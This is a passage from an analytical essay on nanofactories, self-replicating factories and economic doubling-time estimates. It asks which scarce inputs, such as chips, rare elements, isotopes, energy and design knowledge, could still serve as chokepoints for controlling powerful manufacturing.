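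Errors are hard to avoid because self-assembling parts can get stuck in a wrong arrangement that is almost as stable as the right one. Cells use energy to detect and reject mistakes. Under ARIA's cruder plan, teams could use light, sound, magnetic fields or flowing liquid to create conditions throughout the reactor in which wrong bonds break more easily than right ones. If this works, it will produce better materials without anyone controlling where each molecule goes.

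The programme ends in August 2029, so it is unlikely to produce anything like a nanofactory this decade. It could still lead to a good magnet without rare earths, which would weaken whoever controls their supply, even if the process could make nothing else.

### Could AI close the gap quickly?

These comparisons all describe what people have achieved with limited help from AI. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the effects of AI, expects much faster progress once there is a vast population of AI agents that outperform people. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that a year or two into this process, the agents will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies", including molecular nanotechnology.

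Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, splits this claim into two parts. The first, which it considers quite plausible, is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research. The second is that a shortage of excellent researchers is the main thing holding back technologies such as nanofactories. Epoch AI replies that almost nobody has tried to work out how hard these technologies are to develop, so nobody knows whether two years would be enough.

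To find out, it proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state what AI systems they are assuming and how many, and then estimate how long those systems would take or what resources they would need. The estimate would be useful even if the assumed AI were not superhuman. If a billion AI systems with the skill of top human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems would fail, the estimate would at least show which obstacle smarter ones had to overcome.

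Epoch AI thinks futurists' forecasts have a reasonable record, but admits that it chose successful examples and that including failed attempts might make the record look worse. One example is Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, which the National Research Council had also compared with Drexler's. As far as Epoch AI knows, nobody has published an estimate of this kind for a nanofactory, but CBN's papers give some idea of what it would contain.

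AI could greatly speed up several parts of the work. It could search for new tool molecules, simulate their reactions and suggest which are worth making. It could also run the microscopes. At one attempt a minute, an automatic microscope would repeat all 351 carbon placements in the May paper in about six hours. An automatic system would have to recognise the state of a tool reliably from its image, and Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to do this.

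Other parts depend on the physical world. To prepare a sample, CBN bakes the silicon for several hours at 650°C, heats it further, lets it cool and adds the tool molecules in a vacuum. Someone has to make each new molecule before anyone can test it. More laboratories could do these jobs in parallel, but they would need more microscopes, vacuum chambers and liquid helium. They would also have to wait for one experiment to finish before running another that depends on its result.

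Suppose a nanofactory would take 60 years at the current rate, which was titotal's minimum, and AI cut the time needed for thinking and planning to almost nothing. If unavoidable physical work made up a quarter of those 60 years, the project would still take about 15 years. It could be finished in two years only if physical work made up no more than about 3 per cent. Ten generations of machinery, built and tested one after another at six months each, would take five years, however many AI researchers were available.

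These shares and durations are guesses, and AI could reduce them as well. Better simulations would mean fewer experiments, especially failed ones. The first fast molecular machines would run experiments far more quickly than a microscope can. Progress would therefore be slowest before such machines exist, which is the stage the field is in now. Simulations are not yet good enough for researchers to skip this stage. CBN's calculations could not determine which of two nearly equal bonds would break, and a factory would depend on a great many such details.

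AI may help the protein route more than the microscope route. One tube can hold trillions of copies of a new protein, and a laboratory can test thousands of designs side by side, so large numbers of AI designers would have plenty of experiments to learn from. A microscope that works on one site at a time produces far less data. However, the protein route needs more generations to reach stiff materials such as diamond.

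Snodin's forecast shows how sensitive the date is to these questions. Raising his 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040 to 80 per cent, while keeping his other figures, would raise the chance of AI delivering advanced nanotechnology by then from about 3 per cent to 16 per cent. The result also depends on his 40 per cent chance that AI would deliver the technology in time if it is feasible, a figure Epoch AI wants someone to work out properly.

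On this evidence, a nanofactory within two years of superhuman AI looks unlikely, because too many untried steps would have to work almost the first time. About a decade is much more plausible, if the chemistry allows such a factory at all. Forecasts of 60 years or more are based on a small field moving at its past pace, so they are a poor guide to a world with millions of capable AIs doing research.

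Drexler now gives nanotechnology a smaller role than this debate might suggest. He argues in his essay that AI-driven advances in robotics, research and ordinary production point toward much the same outcome, and he calls the physical technologies "secondary". If he is right, factories of conventional machines could change what a small group can make long before anyone can build a gram of diamond atom by atom.

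## Can a factory of ordinary machines copy itself, and how small could it be?

A large enough set of ordinary machines can copy itself with people running it, as the world's mines, mills and workshops together already do. But nobody has built a compact factory that can copy itself from raw materials, and nobody knows how small one could be. Size matters for control through scarce materials because a company or a sect might hide a self-copying factory the size of a large workshop, but not one the size of an industrial economy.

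### A machine that contains its own description

Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine uses one description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore has to cover only the machinery. This answers an old objection that no machine can copy itself from a description, because the description would be part of the machine and would have to describe itself, then describe that description, and so on without end.

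A designer can also add a product to the description. The machine then makes that product along with each copy of itself. The product can be anything the constructor can build from the available parts.

Von Neumann proved that a machine can copy itself in principle, but his proof was about an abstract grid of cells, each of which could be in any of 29 states, and it didn't show how to build such a machine. He described a physical version only informally. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study on space factories, describes that version as a machine in a "sea" of spare parts that picks one up, checks it against its instructions and throws it back if it is the wrong one.

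How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on how complete the parts it starts with are. NASA's team imagined a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. A real prototype, described in *Robotic self-replication*, does more by assembling a working copy of itself from six subsystems, but it doesn't make any of those subsystems.

### Three kinds of closure

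Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information. A closed factory makes all its own parts, generates its own power and controls its own work. If it falls short in any of these, it depends on outside help. To make all its own parts, it must be able to make every kind, in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

Designers can fill a gap by adding a machine that makes the missing part, but the new machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the condition for this process to end. If each kind of part requires, on average, one or more new kinds, the list grows forever. If the average is some number *m* below one, a list that starts with *N* kinds of part grows to about

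*N* / (1 − *m*)

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 if *m* is 0.5, but 100,000 if *m* is 0.99. The size of the smallest closed factory therefore depends heavily on how many parts its machines have in common. A designer who uses the same few motors, screws and bearings everywhere can keep the number of kinds small.

Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, came close to a limited kind of closure. It turned iron ore and coal from Ford's own mines into finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle say it made nearly all the cars' parts. To copy itself, however, the complex would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and lathes.

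### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed early design came from NASA's ten-week study in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Merkle report that the study's leaders wanted to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on it, and four participants broke away to form their own team.

The team proposed landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon. It would unfold into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Five robots would melt the soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and others would dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant. The plant would extract the useful elements, mostly by dissolving minerals in acid. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them. The team's estimates of the power needed ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, which shows how rough the design was.

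The study's two best-known figures, a 100-tonne seed and a copying time of one year, were trial values rather than calculated minimums. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could land roughly that much. They also found that some equipment was already close to its smallest practical size. For instance, each of the design's two acid plants had to weigh about a tonne. Freitas and Zachary then estimated what machinery the seed would need to make 100 tonnes of its own parts in a year.

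The design's appeal was how fast it could grow. If new machines joined the building work as soon as they were ready, the factory would double in about eight months instead of a year. Freitas and Zachary calculated that it could produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than four billion after 18, which they compared to the output of all human industry. An earlier NASA working group had estimated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, while a self-replicating system would take less than 20.

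Freitas and Zachary also worked out how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to get every element it needed:

| Mix of elements in the factory | Number of elements | Soil needed for a 100-tonne copy (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar design | 18 | 4,500 |
| Typical US use of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 163,100 |
| All of US industry | 84 | 298,400 |

In all three cases, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of the material it needed from 1,400 tonnes of soil or less. Most of the digging would be for the last few per cent, so Freitas and Zachary suggested that importing this remainder might be cheaper. They called such imports "vitamin parts" and expected them to include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

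The table covers only elements. A factory can have all the silicon it needs and still be unable to make a chip. The closure of 90 to 96 per cent that writers often quote for factories like this one comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. Nobody has calculated what share of its own parts NASA's factory could have made. The design allowed about seven tonnes of equipment for making electronics. A single EUV lithography machine now weighs more than the entire seed, although the chips of 1980 were far simpler to make.

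Frosch said in 1979 that the technology already existed and that development might take a decade or so. He left NASA in 1981, and the agency never funded the project. More than 40 years later, Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, still describes self-replication as a near-term capability.

### Who controls the last four per cent?

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 per cent of its own mass, so each copy needs four tonnes of imports. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024 and require about 4,000 tonnes of imports. Ten more doublings would take the total to about four million tonnes. Whoever supplies the missing four per cent could stop the growth at any point by withholding it. The existing factories would keep running until their imported parts wore out.

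Stockpiling would not help the owner much, because a hidden store of 40 tonnes would be enough for only ten more factories, or about three and a half doublings. Raising closure to 99.9 per cent would help more, because each copy would then need only 100 kilograms of imports. Ten doublings would need about 100 tonnes, which a smuggler could move in a few trucks.

But percentages by mass can be misleading, because the parts that are hardest to make are often the lightest. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's point that it takes many tonnes of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. On Earth, a factory with 90 per cent closure that lacks only bearings and copper wire could be harder to control than one with 99.9 per cent closure that lacks only advanced chips, because bearings and wire are sold almost everywhere.

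The RepRap project shows how little control a supplier has when the parts a machine cannot make for itself are common. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started it in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print its own parts. The first version, Darwin, could print about half of its parts by number, not counting fasteners. It could not print its motors, circuit boards, steel rods, drive belts or heated nozzle, and a person had to assemble it. By 2008 one printer had made the plastic parts for a working copy. Hobbyists around the world then built their own, because they could buy everything else from ordinary shops.

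NASA's team planned to reach full replication in three stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from large ready-made units, then from separate chips, motors and gears. Finally, it would build the machines that make those parts. The robot with six subsystems belongs to the first stage. RepRap makes some of its parts, but people have to assemble them, and neither machine can make a motor or a chip.

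*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines that cannot copy themselves. About 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over some 20 years, would first build crude tools comparable to those of the 1700s. Each generation of equipment would then build a better one. The lunar industry would at first import complete electronic units, then only chips, and would eventually make its own lithography machines. Chips weigh very little, but Metzger and colleagues calculate that a growing industry would need so many that launching them would become unaffordable within a few decades.

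On Earth, a small actor could follow the same path without paying for rockets. It would still depend on a chip supplier until late in the process, and it would need more chips with every doubling. The supplier would lose this leverage once the actor's industry could make adequate chips itself, even ones well behind the best available.

### How fast could an economy copy itself?

Recent estimates of doubling times come mostly from people who expect AI to take over human work. The research organisation Forethought gives one in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. Forethought expects AI first to direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and the whole system could start to copy itself.

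Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, one of which compares the value factories add with the cost of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take roughly two years to add as much value as those assets are worth. Running factories day and night and managing them better might reduce this to a year or less.

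The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and Forethought assumes that a robot could do six times as much work by running all day at the pace of the best workers. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth would also require building new factories quickly, which is expensive. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, Forethought again gets about a year. Elsewhere in the same note, however, it puts the first doublings at "a few years".

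Both methods assume that owners reinvest everything they produce. If they reinvested only a fifth, roughly today's share, doubling would take about five times as long.

Forethought then expects growth to accelerate, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. It guesses that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the robots would double 18 times in about six years, and the next doubling would take less than a week. Forethought counts fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots today, so after 18 doublings there would be up to about 26 billion.

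Forethought bases its figure for the fastest possible doubling time, days or weeks, mainly on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought grants that fruit flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy, and offers rats as a more conservative comparison. It also extends the learning curves until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. The second result is absurd, and shows how unreliable such curves become when extended over a billionfold increase in production.

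A more detailed calculation from 2026 supports the one-year figure. It uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each one uses. Robots and computers replace all the workers, but production methods otherwise stay the same. With only one industry, the fastest possible growth rate would be

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*

where *a* is the share of output used up in production, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *b* is the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. If *a* were 0.5, *d* 0.1 and *b* 0.6, for example, the economy would grow at a continuous rate of 67 per cent a year and double in about a year. The full calculation does the same for all 398 industries at once.

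The resulting doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, or nine months if they never stop. With a plausible amount of consumption, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. The first doublings would probably be slower, because the present US economy has too many services and too few mines and machine works for the fastest growth, and changing that mix would take several years.

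Construction delays slow growth more than they would in a normal economy. If everything else doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up materials while the rest of the economy grows about fivefold. The calculation includes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Six months is fast but has been done before. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although chip plants usually take years.

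Chip supply is the more serious objection. In online discussion of the 2026 calculation, one critic argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main limit on growth. The economist answers that chips make up a small part of all physical capital, so a growing economy could afford to build extra chip plants early. But money may not be enough, because one company makes every EUV machine and took 17 years to develop them. The tables average all the firms in an industry, so they cannot show a bottleneck at a single supplier. The economy might use older kinds of chips instead, which are easier to make in large numbers, but its robots would then need software that runs well on them.

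Energy also limits how fast an economy can double. If a power system takes a year to generate the energy used to build it, an economy that depends on it needs at least about eight months to double. A follow-up to the 2026 calculation estimates that solar power made with present methods takes 1.6 years, so doubling would take at least about 13 months. It also describes a system designed to copy itself as fast as possible, with solar panels made of thin plastic film that last only a year and iron-air batteries that store power for the night. Even with transmission lines 1,000 kilometres long, this system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. When the factories that make it and the usual delays are included, it could double in about 16 days.

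The 16-day figure covers only energy, so it does not show that an economy could double that fast. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and could take much longer to double. The design also depends on solar cells and catalysts that nobody has yet shown can last a year in use at this scale.

### The smallest closed factory

All these estimates describe a whole economy copying itself. The 2026 calculation starts with about $34 trillion of buildings, machines and infrastructure, including every mine, power line and machine shop in the United States. A system that large contains nearly everything it needs, so its doubling time doesn't show whether a small part of it could grow alone. At one doubling a year, a group with $100 million of machinery would match the US stock in about 18 years, but only if its machines formed a closed set from the start.

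One engineer has proposed a much smaller starting point, a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and miniature machine tools. Given 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, it would build another shed in about five weeks. The engineer starts from an estimate that a human machinist would need a year to make all the tools in a normal machine shop. Tools a fifth of the usual size work five times as fast, and a robot can work four times as many hours as a person. The engineer then doubles the time because robots are clumsy, which gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

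By weight, the supplies would be 92 per cent steel and 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid. The remaining 2 per cent, about a kilogram for each shed, would include the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. This is a small amount for one shed, but the planned billion sheds would need about a million tonnes. Each shed would also depend on an AI in a distant data centre, whose owner could switch it off.

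Critics in the online debate thought the proposal greatly underestimates how much a machine shop buys from outside suppliers. Cutting tools wear out, and even the older steel types need uncommon metals. Motors need special magnetic steel in thin insulated sheets. One critic with experience of automated machining said that even after a decade of work on removing people from the process, they still had to step in when the machines needed attention. Another argued that the industrial economy is already a self-copying machine, and that replacing its best materials and methods with simpler ones would only make it less efficient.

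The engineer replied that efficiency is not the aim, because a shed that wastes steel but copies itself quickly could still outgrow a better factory that cannot. Machinists also learned between about 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, so errors need not build up from copy to copy. These are good answers about metalworking, but they do not apply to the electronics.

A closed version would also have to be far larger than one shed. Small batches of molten steel lose heat too quickly, and the engineer guesses that the smallest practical batch is about a cubic metre, enough for 100 sheds. One mill could supply 15,000 sheds, weighing 750 tonnes in total. The system would still need mines, a power supply and a chip plant, each with its own smallest practical size.

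In designs for space, too, small seeds leave out the hardest parts. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) aims for a seed of eight tonnes, but the seed would make tools more primitive than the ones it arrived with. The factory in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) would import most of its complicated machinery from Earth.

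Physics does not require a self-copying system to be large. Freitas and Merkle cite a scientific panel that put the smallest possible free-living cell of the familiar kind at about 250 nanometres across. But cells use molecular machinery rather than furnaces and lathes. For ordinary machines, Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and it is still unknown today. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* calls self-copying machines "poorly characterized as a field of engineering" and suggests that people find the idea of a compact one faintly ridiculous. To settle the question, someone would have to list every part in a closed factory, then every machine and material needed to make those parts, and so on until there was nothing left to add. Nobody has published such a list for a factory that makes its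 own chips.

The answer depends largely on which chips the factory needs. A closed factory that made leading-edge chips would probably be enormous, because it would have to reproduce the work of ASML and its many suppliers. Chips like those of the 1970s would require much simpler equipment, but they could not run the AI meant to replace the workers. Freitas and Zachary also mention that people could live in the factory and help it reproduce. A small country or a large sect might manage this without advanced chips, but its factory could grow only as fast as it found people to run the machines.

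## Which inputs would stay scarce?

A working general-purpose fabricator would make many scarce things plentiful, but not all of them, because it rearranges atoms and cannot turn one element into another. Foresight Institute's *What sort of abundance will nanotechnology bring?* notes that a nanofactory could make diamonds from any cheap source of carbon but would need a gram of gold atoms to make a gram of gold.

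The effect of atomically precise manufacturing on a chokepoint depends on why the input is scarce. Some inputs are scarce because their atoms are hard to arrange, and others because the atoms are rare. Energy, land and knowledge are scarce for other reasons.

### Hard to arrange

Freitas (2000), in *Tangible Nanomoney*, concludes that nothing could serve as money if its value came only from the arrangement of common atoms, because anyone with a nanofactory could copy it. Diamond is one such arrangement, of carbon atoms. In 1995 the world bought about 19 million carats of polished diamonds, or 3.8 tonnes. At a kilogram an hour, one of Drexler's desktop factories could make that much in about five months.

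Most of today's chokepoints exist because a product is hard to make, so better manufacturing could remove them. A computer chip is mainly silicon, which makes up 28 per cent of the Earth's crust, plus thin layers of metal and traces of other elements. Its price reflects the difficulty of arranging these materials precisely. A machine that could arrange them directly would not need an EUV lithography machine, so it would remove both the chip and lithography chokepoints. A coarser fabricator would have to build the lithography machine first. Freitas and Merkle identify computers as the products molecular manufacturing would most clearly improve.

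Some inputs are scarce because they contain an element that is hard to process, even though the element itself is fairly common. The strongest permanent magnets, for example, contain neodymium, which is called a "rare earth" but makes up about 40 grams of each tonne of the Earth's crust, compared with 60 grams for copper. Neodymium is easy to restrict mainly because few plants separate it from the chemically similar elements found with it, and a fabricator might build such a plant.

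Aluminium went through this change in the nineteenth century. It makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, yet in 1884 it cost $16 a pound and jewellers treated it as a precious metal. A cheap electrical process, discovered in 1886, brought the price down to 19 cents by 1914 (Freitas 2006, *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*).

A fabricator removes this kind of scarcity only if it can handle the required materials and its owner has a design. A nanofactory limited to carbon products may have difficulty with the materials, although it might still make computers of a different kind.

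### Rare elements in ordinary rock

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the work needed to extract an element from a mixture. For one mole, or about 6 × 10²³ atoms, it is

*W* = *RT* ln(1/*x*)

where *R* is the gas constant (8.31 joules per mole per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature and *x* is the fraction of atoms that belong to the wanted element. *Physical energy cost serves as the "invisible hand" governing economic valuation* (2023) applies a formula of this kind to elements in the crust. It assumes an ideal mixture, in which the atoms do not hold on to their neighbours, so real rock takes more work.

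About one atom in 50,000 in average rock is copper. The minimum work needed to separate it out is *RT* times the natural logarithm of 50,000. At room temperature *RT* is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole and the logarithm is 10.8, so the minimum is about 27 kilojoules per mole, or roughly 0.4 megajoules per kilogram of copper. A one-kilowatt heater uses that much energy in seven minutes.

This minimum rises only with the logarithm of an element's rarity, so rarity makes little difference to it. Gold, at one atom in three billion, is about 60,000 times rarer than copper, but its minimum work per mole is only twice as high. Gold's minimum per kilogram is about 0.27 megajoules, which is lower than copper's because gold atoms are heavier.

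In practice, most of the energy goes into handling the rock. Producing a tonne of copper would take about 17,000 tonnes of average rock, or some 20,000 after allowing for losses. Copper mines now process about 200 tonnes of much richer ore for each tonne of metal, and crushing and grinding it takes roughly 12 kilowatt-hours per tonne. At that rate, crushing and grinding 20,000 tonnes of average rock would take about 860 megajoules for each kilogram of copper, some 2,000 times the theoretical minimum.

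Even this figure is optimistic. In a good ore, copper sits in separate mineral grains that miners can sort from the ground-up rock. In ordinary rock, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so a refinery would have to destroy the crystals chemically. By one estimate, energy use jumps by a factor of 100 to 1,000 when miners run out of separate grains. In *The energy needed to concentrate minerals from common rocks*, Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues (2019) modelled extracting copper from average rock with the best current equipment and found that the energy needed would be about ten times an earlier theoretical estimate.

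A machine that sorted the rock atom by atom would be even less efficient. Freitas imagines a ten-kilogram desktop refinery that runs on a megawatt and processes about 16,000 tons of rock a year. It would use $900,000 of electricity to produce about one ounce of gold, worth $300 at the time. Because it has to handle three billion atoms for every gold atom it keeps, it uses almost four billion times the theoretical minimum energy. Running such refineries on humanity's entire energy supply would have produced only about 300 tons of gold a year, a fifth of what mines then produced.

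Once fabricators exist, control over rare elements would still restrict anyone who needs huge amounts, but most projects do not need that much. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, grinding enough average rock for a kilogram of copper would cost about $24. If breaking down the crystals made this a hundred times more expensive, a group that needed only ten kilograms would pay $24,000. It would also have to dig up 200 tonnes of rock, equivalent to a cube just over four metres wide.

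The same rock contains other useful elements, so a refinery could spread the cost across them. 20,000 tonnes of average rock hold about 800 kg of neodymium, 46 kg of tin and 5 kg of indium. A refinery could also start with richer material, such as scrap electronics or waste from gold mines, which Freitas notes holds about 300 times as much gold as ordinary rock. To make a rare element a reliable chokepoint, governments would have to control old machines and waste heaps as well as mines.

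### Isotopes

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a tool that selects atoms by how they bond cannot easily sort them. Separating isotopes is therefore a further task, even for someone with plenty of the element.

This matters most for nuclear weapons, which depend on particular isotopes. A fabricator could not make those isotopes by rearranging ordinary feedstock. Its owner would still need suitable starting material and a separate plant to process it, and governments could watch for both. However, a capable fabricator might help to build the plant, since that is a matter of arranging atoms. The nuclear chokepoint would be weaker than it is today, but it would probably outlast the one for chips.

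### Doing without the rare element

Designers can often avoid rare elements, and supporters of molecular manufacturing expect this to be normal practice. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* says that plain bulk chemicals would be enough and that rare elements "could be avoided", though they might be useful in trace amounts.

Copper is a good example because people use it mainly to carry electricity. An aluminium wire of the same thickness conducts 61 per cent as well but weighs less than a third as much, so a thicker aluminium wire can match a copper one at half the weight. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Carbon is another possibility, since some individual nanotubes conduct electricity very well. Nobody has yet made long carbon cables that match copper, but a nanofactory would be well suited to aligning the enormous numbers of nanotubes they would need.

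An element is harder to replace when a device depends on a property of the atom itself. Some lasers and optical amplifiers, for example, rely on the exact colours of light that a certain rare-earth atom gives off. Another element would not work in the same device, though a designer might be able to use a different device instead.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, worked out which elements would run short first if the whole economy grew very fast. The 2026 estimates of doubling times in the previous section come from the same series, which Binder discussed in an interview with Forethought. The table shows how much of each element his lightweight solar power system would need. For comparison, the world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. "Reserves" are known deposits that miners could extract profitably today.

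| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 terawatts (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | Under 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run short at around five times present world power, and tin and nickel before 1,000 terawatts. These shortages wouldn't necessarily stop growth. Seawater contains a vast amount of iodine, though it costs more to extract. The design uses caesium only in the layer that absorbs light, and other designs could probably do without it. Known nickel resources are much larger than reserves. According to Forethought's summary, Binder thinks scarcity of raw materials "isn't a hard barrier".

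These limits hardly matter for a small actor. A gigawatt of the same system would need about 3 tonnes of caesium, 91 of iodine and 12 of tin. That much iodine is about 0.3 per cent of annual world production. Caesium would be harder to buy unnoticed because its market is small, but this would only give the builder a reason to choose another design.

### Energy, land and heat

In a sunny place, sunlight delivers about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes panels that convert a quarter of this to electricity. Dust, heat and wiring reduce that output by a fifth, leaving 40 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt needs 25 square kilometres of panels. Freitas allows for more cloud and gets 12.5 watts per square metre, which would mean 80 square kilometres.

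If the computing equipment in a very large AI data centre draws 950 megawatts, running it on sunlight alone would take about 24 square kilometres of panels in a sunny place. Powering the cooling would take more panels.

A fabricator could make solar panels cheaply, but even perfect panels would need five square kilometres to generate a gigawatt, because the strength of sunlight is fixed. The Foresight Institute's claim that cheap solar cells would stop energy costs from limiting economic growth therefore goes too far. Freitas calculated that cheap panels on cheap rural land could produce electricity for a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, but pointed out that buyers would soon bid up the price of the land. Dercuano's *Self replication changes*, a set of personal notes, similarly argues that land and energy become more valuable when machines are abundant. It nevertheless predicts that energy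 itself will become abundant.

Fuel or nuclear power would take up much less land, but the owner would then need a fuel supply or a reactor, either of which could also be a chokepoint.

Binder also explains why a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need about as much material as one built by ordinary factories. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and the strength of those bonds limits how much energy a kilogram can hold, however precisely a machine places the atoms. The physics of conductors sets a similar limit on power lines. The economy could need less material if it used all its power where the sunlight falls. The power system would then need material mainly for the panels, which have to be a few hundred nanometres thick to absorb the light.

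Running machines can take far more energy than making them. Freitas and Merkle calculate a minimum energy use of about 56 megajoules per kilogram of carbon for one inefficient assembler design. At that rate, making 1,000 tonnes of machinery would take as much energy as a gigawatt data centre uses in 16 hours. A group with a nanofactory might easily build a giant data centre but struggle to power it.

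Nearly all the energy a data centre uses ends up as heat. To carry away a gigawatt with water that warms by 10°C, the operator would need about 24 tonnes of water a second, the flow of a small river. Air cooling would avoid the need for this water, but the heat would still have to leave the site. If it escaped from one square kilometre, each square metre would give off 1,000 watts, about as much as the midday sun delivers.

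Heat also limits how much energy people can use on Earth. If humanity released 1,000 terawatts from nuclear reactions, the extra heat would average about 2 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. That is close to the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air since the Industrial Revolution. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the light it captures would have warmed the ground anyway. Freitas estimates that the planet could tolerate about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person, and suggests that a similar limit might one day become international law. Without such a law, a small group could use far more than its share before the planet noticeably warmed.

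### The same task with less energy

Energy looks like the best remaining chokepoint, since nobody can print or copy it. But better machines may do the same work with much less energy, and the possible savings in computing are enormous.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts present chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule and cites an estimate that chips of the same general kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Freitas gives an estimate that Drexler's mechanical computer would carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. That is roughly a thousand times better than today's chips, though an instruction isn't quite the same as an operation on an AI chip.

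The physical limit is far beyond that. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat (Landauer's limit), which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Davidson and his co-authors assume about ten erasures per operation, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle do better.

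Now take a forbidden computation of 10²⁷ operations, which would be a very large AI training run by 2026 standards, and spread it over 30 days:

| Technology | Operations per joule | Average power | Solar panels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chips | 10¹³ | 39 megawatts | 1 square kilometre |
| Best chips of the present kind | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 190 kilowatts | 4,800 square metres |
| Drexler's mechanical computer | 10¹⁶ | 39 kilowatts | 1,000 square metres |
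| Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 13 watts | A third of a square metre |

These figures leave out cooling and assume that the chips never wait for data, so a real run would need more power. Even so, if Drexler's computer works as he calculated, the solar panels would fit on the roof of a large barn instead of filling a solar farm. A machine close to Landauer's limit would use about as much power as a light bulb, though nobody knows how to build one.

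Better software could save as much energy as better hardware, and it wouldn't require a fabricator. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. If a program could learn the same task that efficiently, the training run in the table would need a thousandth of the energy, even on present chips. They guess that software could eventually improve by a factor of about 10¹³, but they call the whole analysis a rough research note.

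The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. Smelting a million tonnes of metal would therefore take a great deal of energy with any technology. Control over energy would remain a serious obstacle to building something enormous, but it might not stop a computation of fixed size for long.

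### Knowledge

Someone with a fabricator and plenty of feedstock still needs a design for the product, software to control the machine and a tested recipe for each chemical reaction. An article published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, describes this as "Hardware becomes software", meaning that if a flexible factory can build almost anything, a person who has one needs only instructions to get another.

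At first, these instructions might be scarcer than any material, because they could be very expensive to produce. CBN needed experiments to learn how well each of its few reactions worked, and a factory would need many more recipes. A product as complex as a leading chip would also need a huge design.

Designs would be hard to keep scarce, because copying them costs almost nothing. The futurist Jamais Cascio recalls that people working on 3D printing were already talking about "Napster fabbing" in 2001. They expected users to share designs for objects as easily as they shared music files on Napster.

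Manufacturing knowledge is much harder to steal today than it would be in an automatic factory, because a lot of it is in people's heads. A spy who copied every drawing of an EUV machine would still lack the experience of the engineers who build, adjust and repair it. A fully automatic factory could not rely on such experience, so its programmers would have to write explicit instructions for every step. A single leak would therefore reveal more as factories came to depend less on people.

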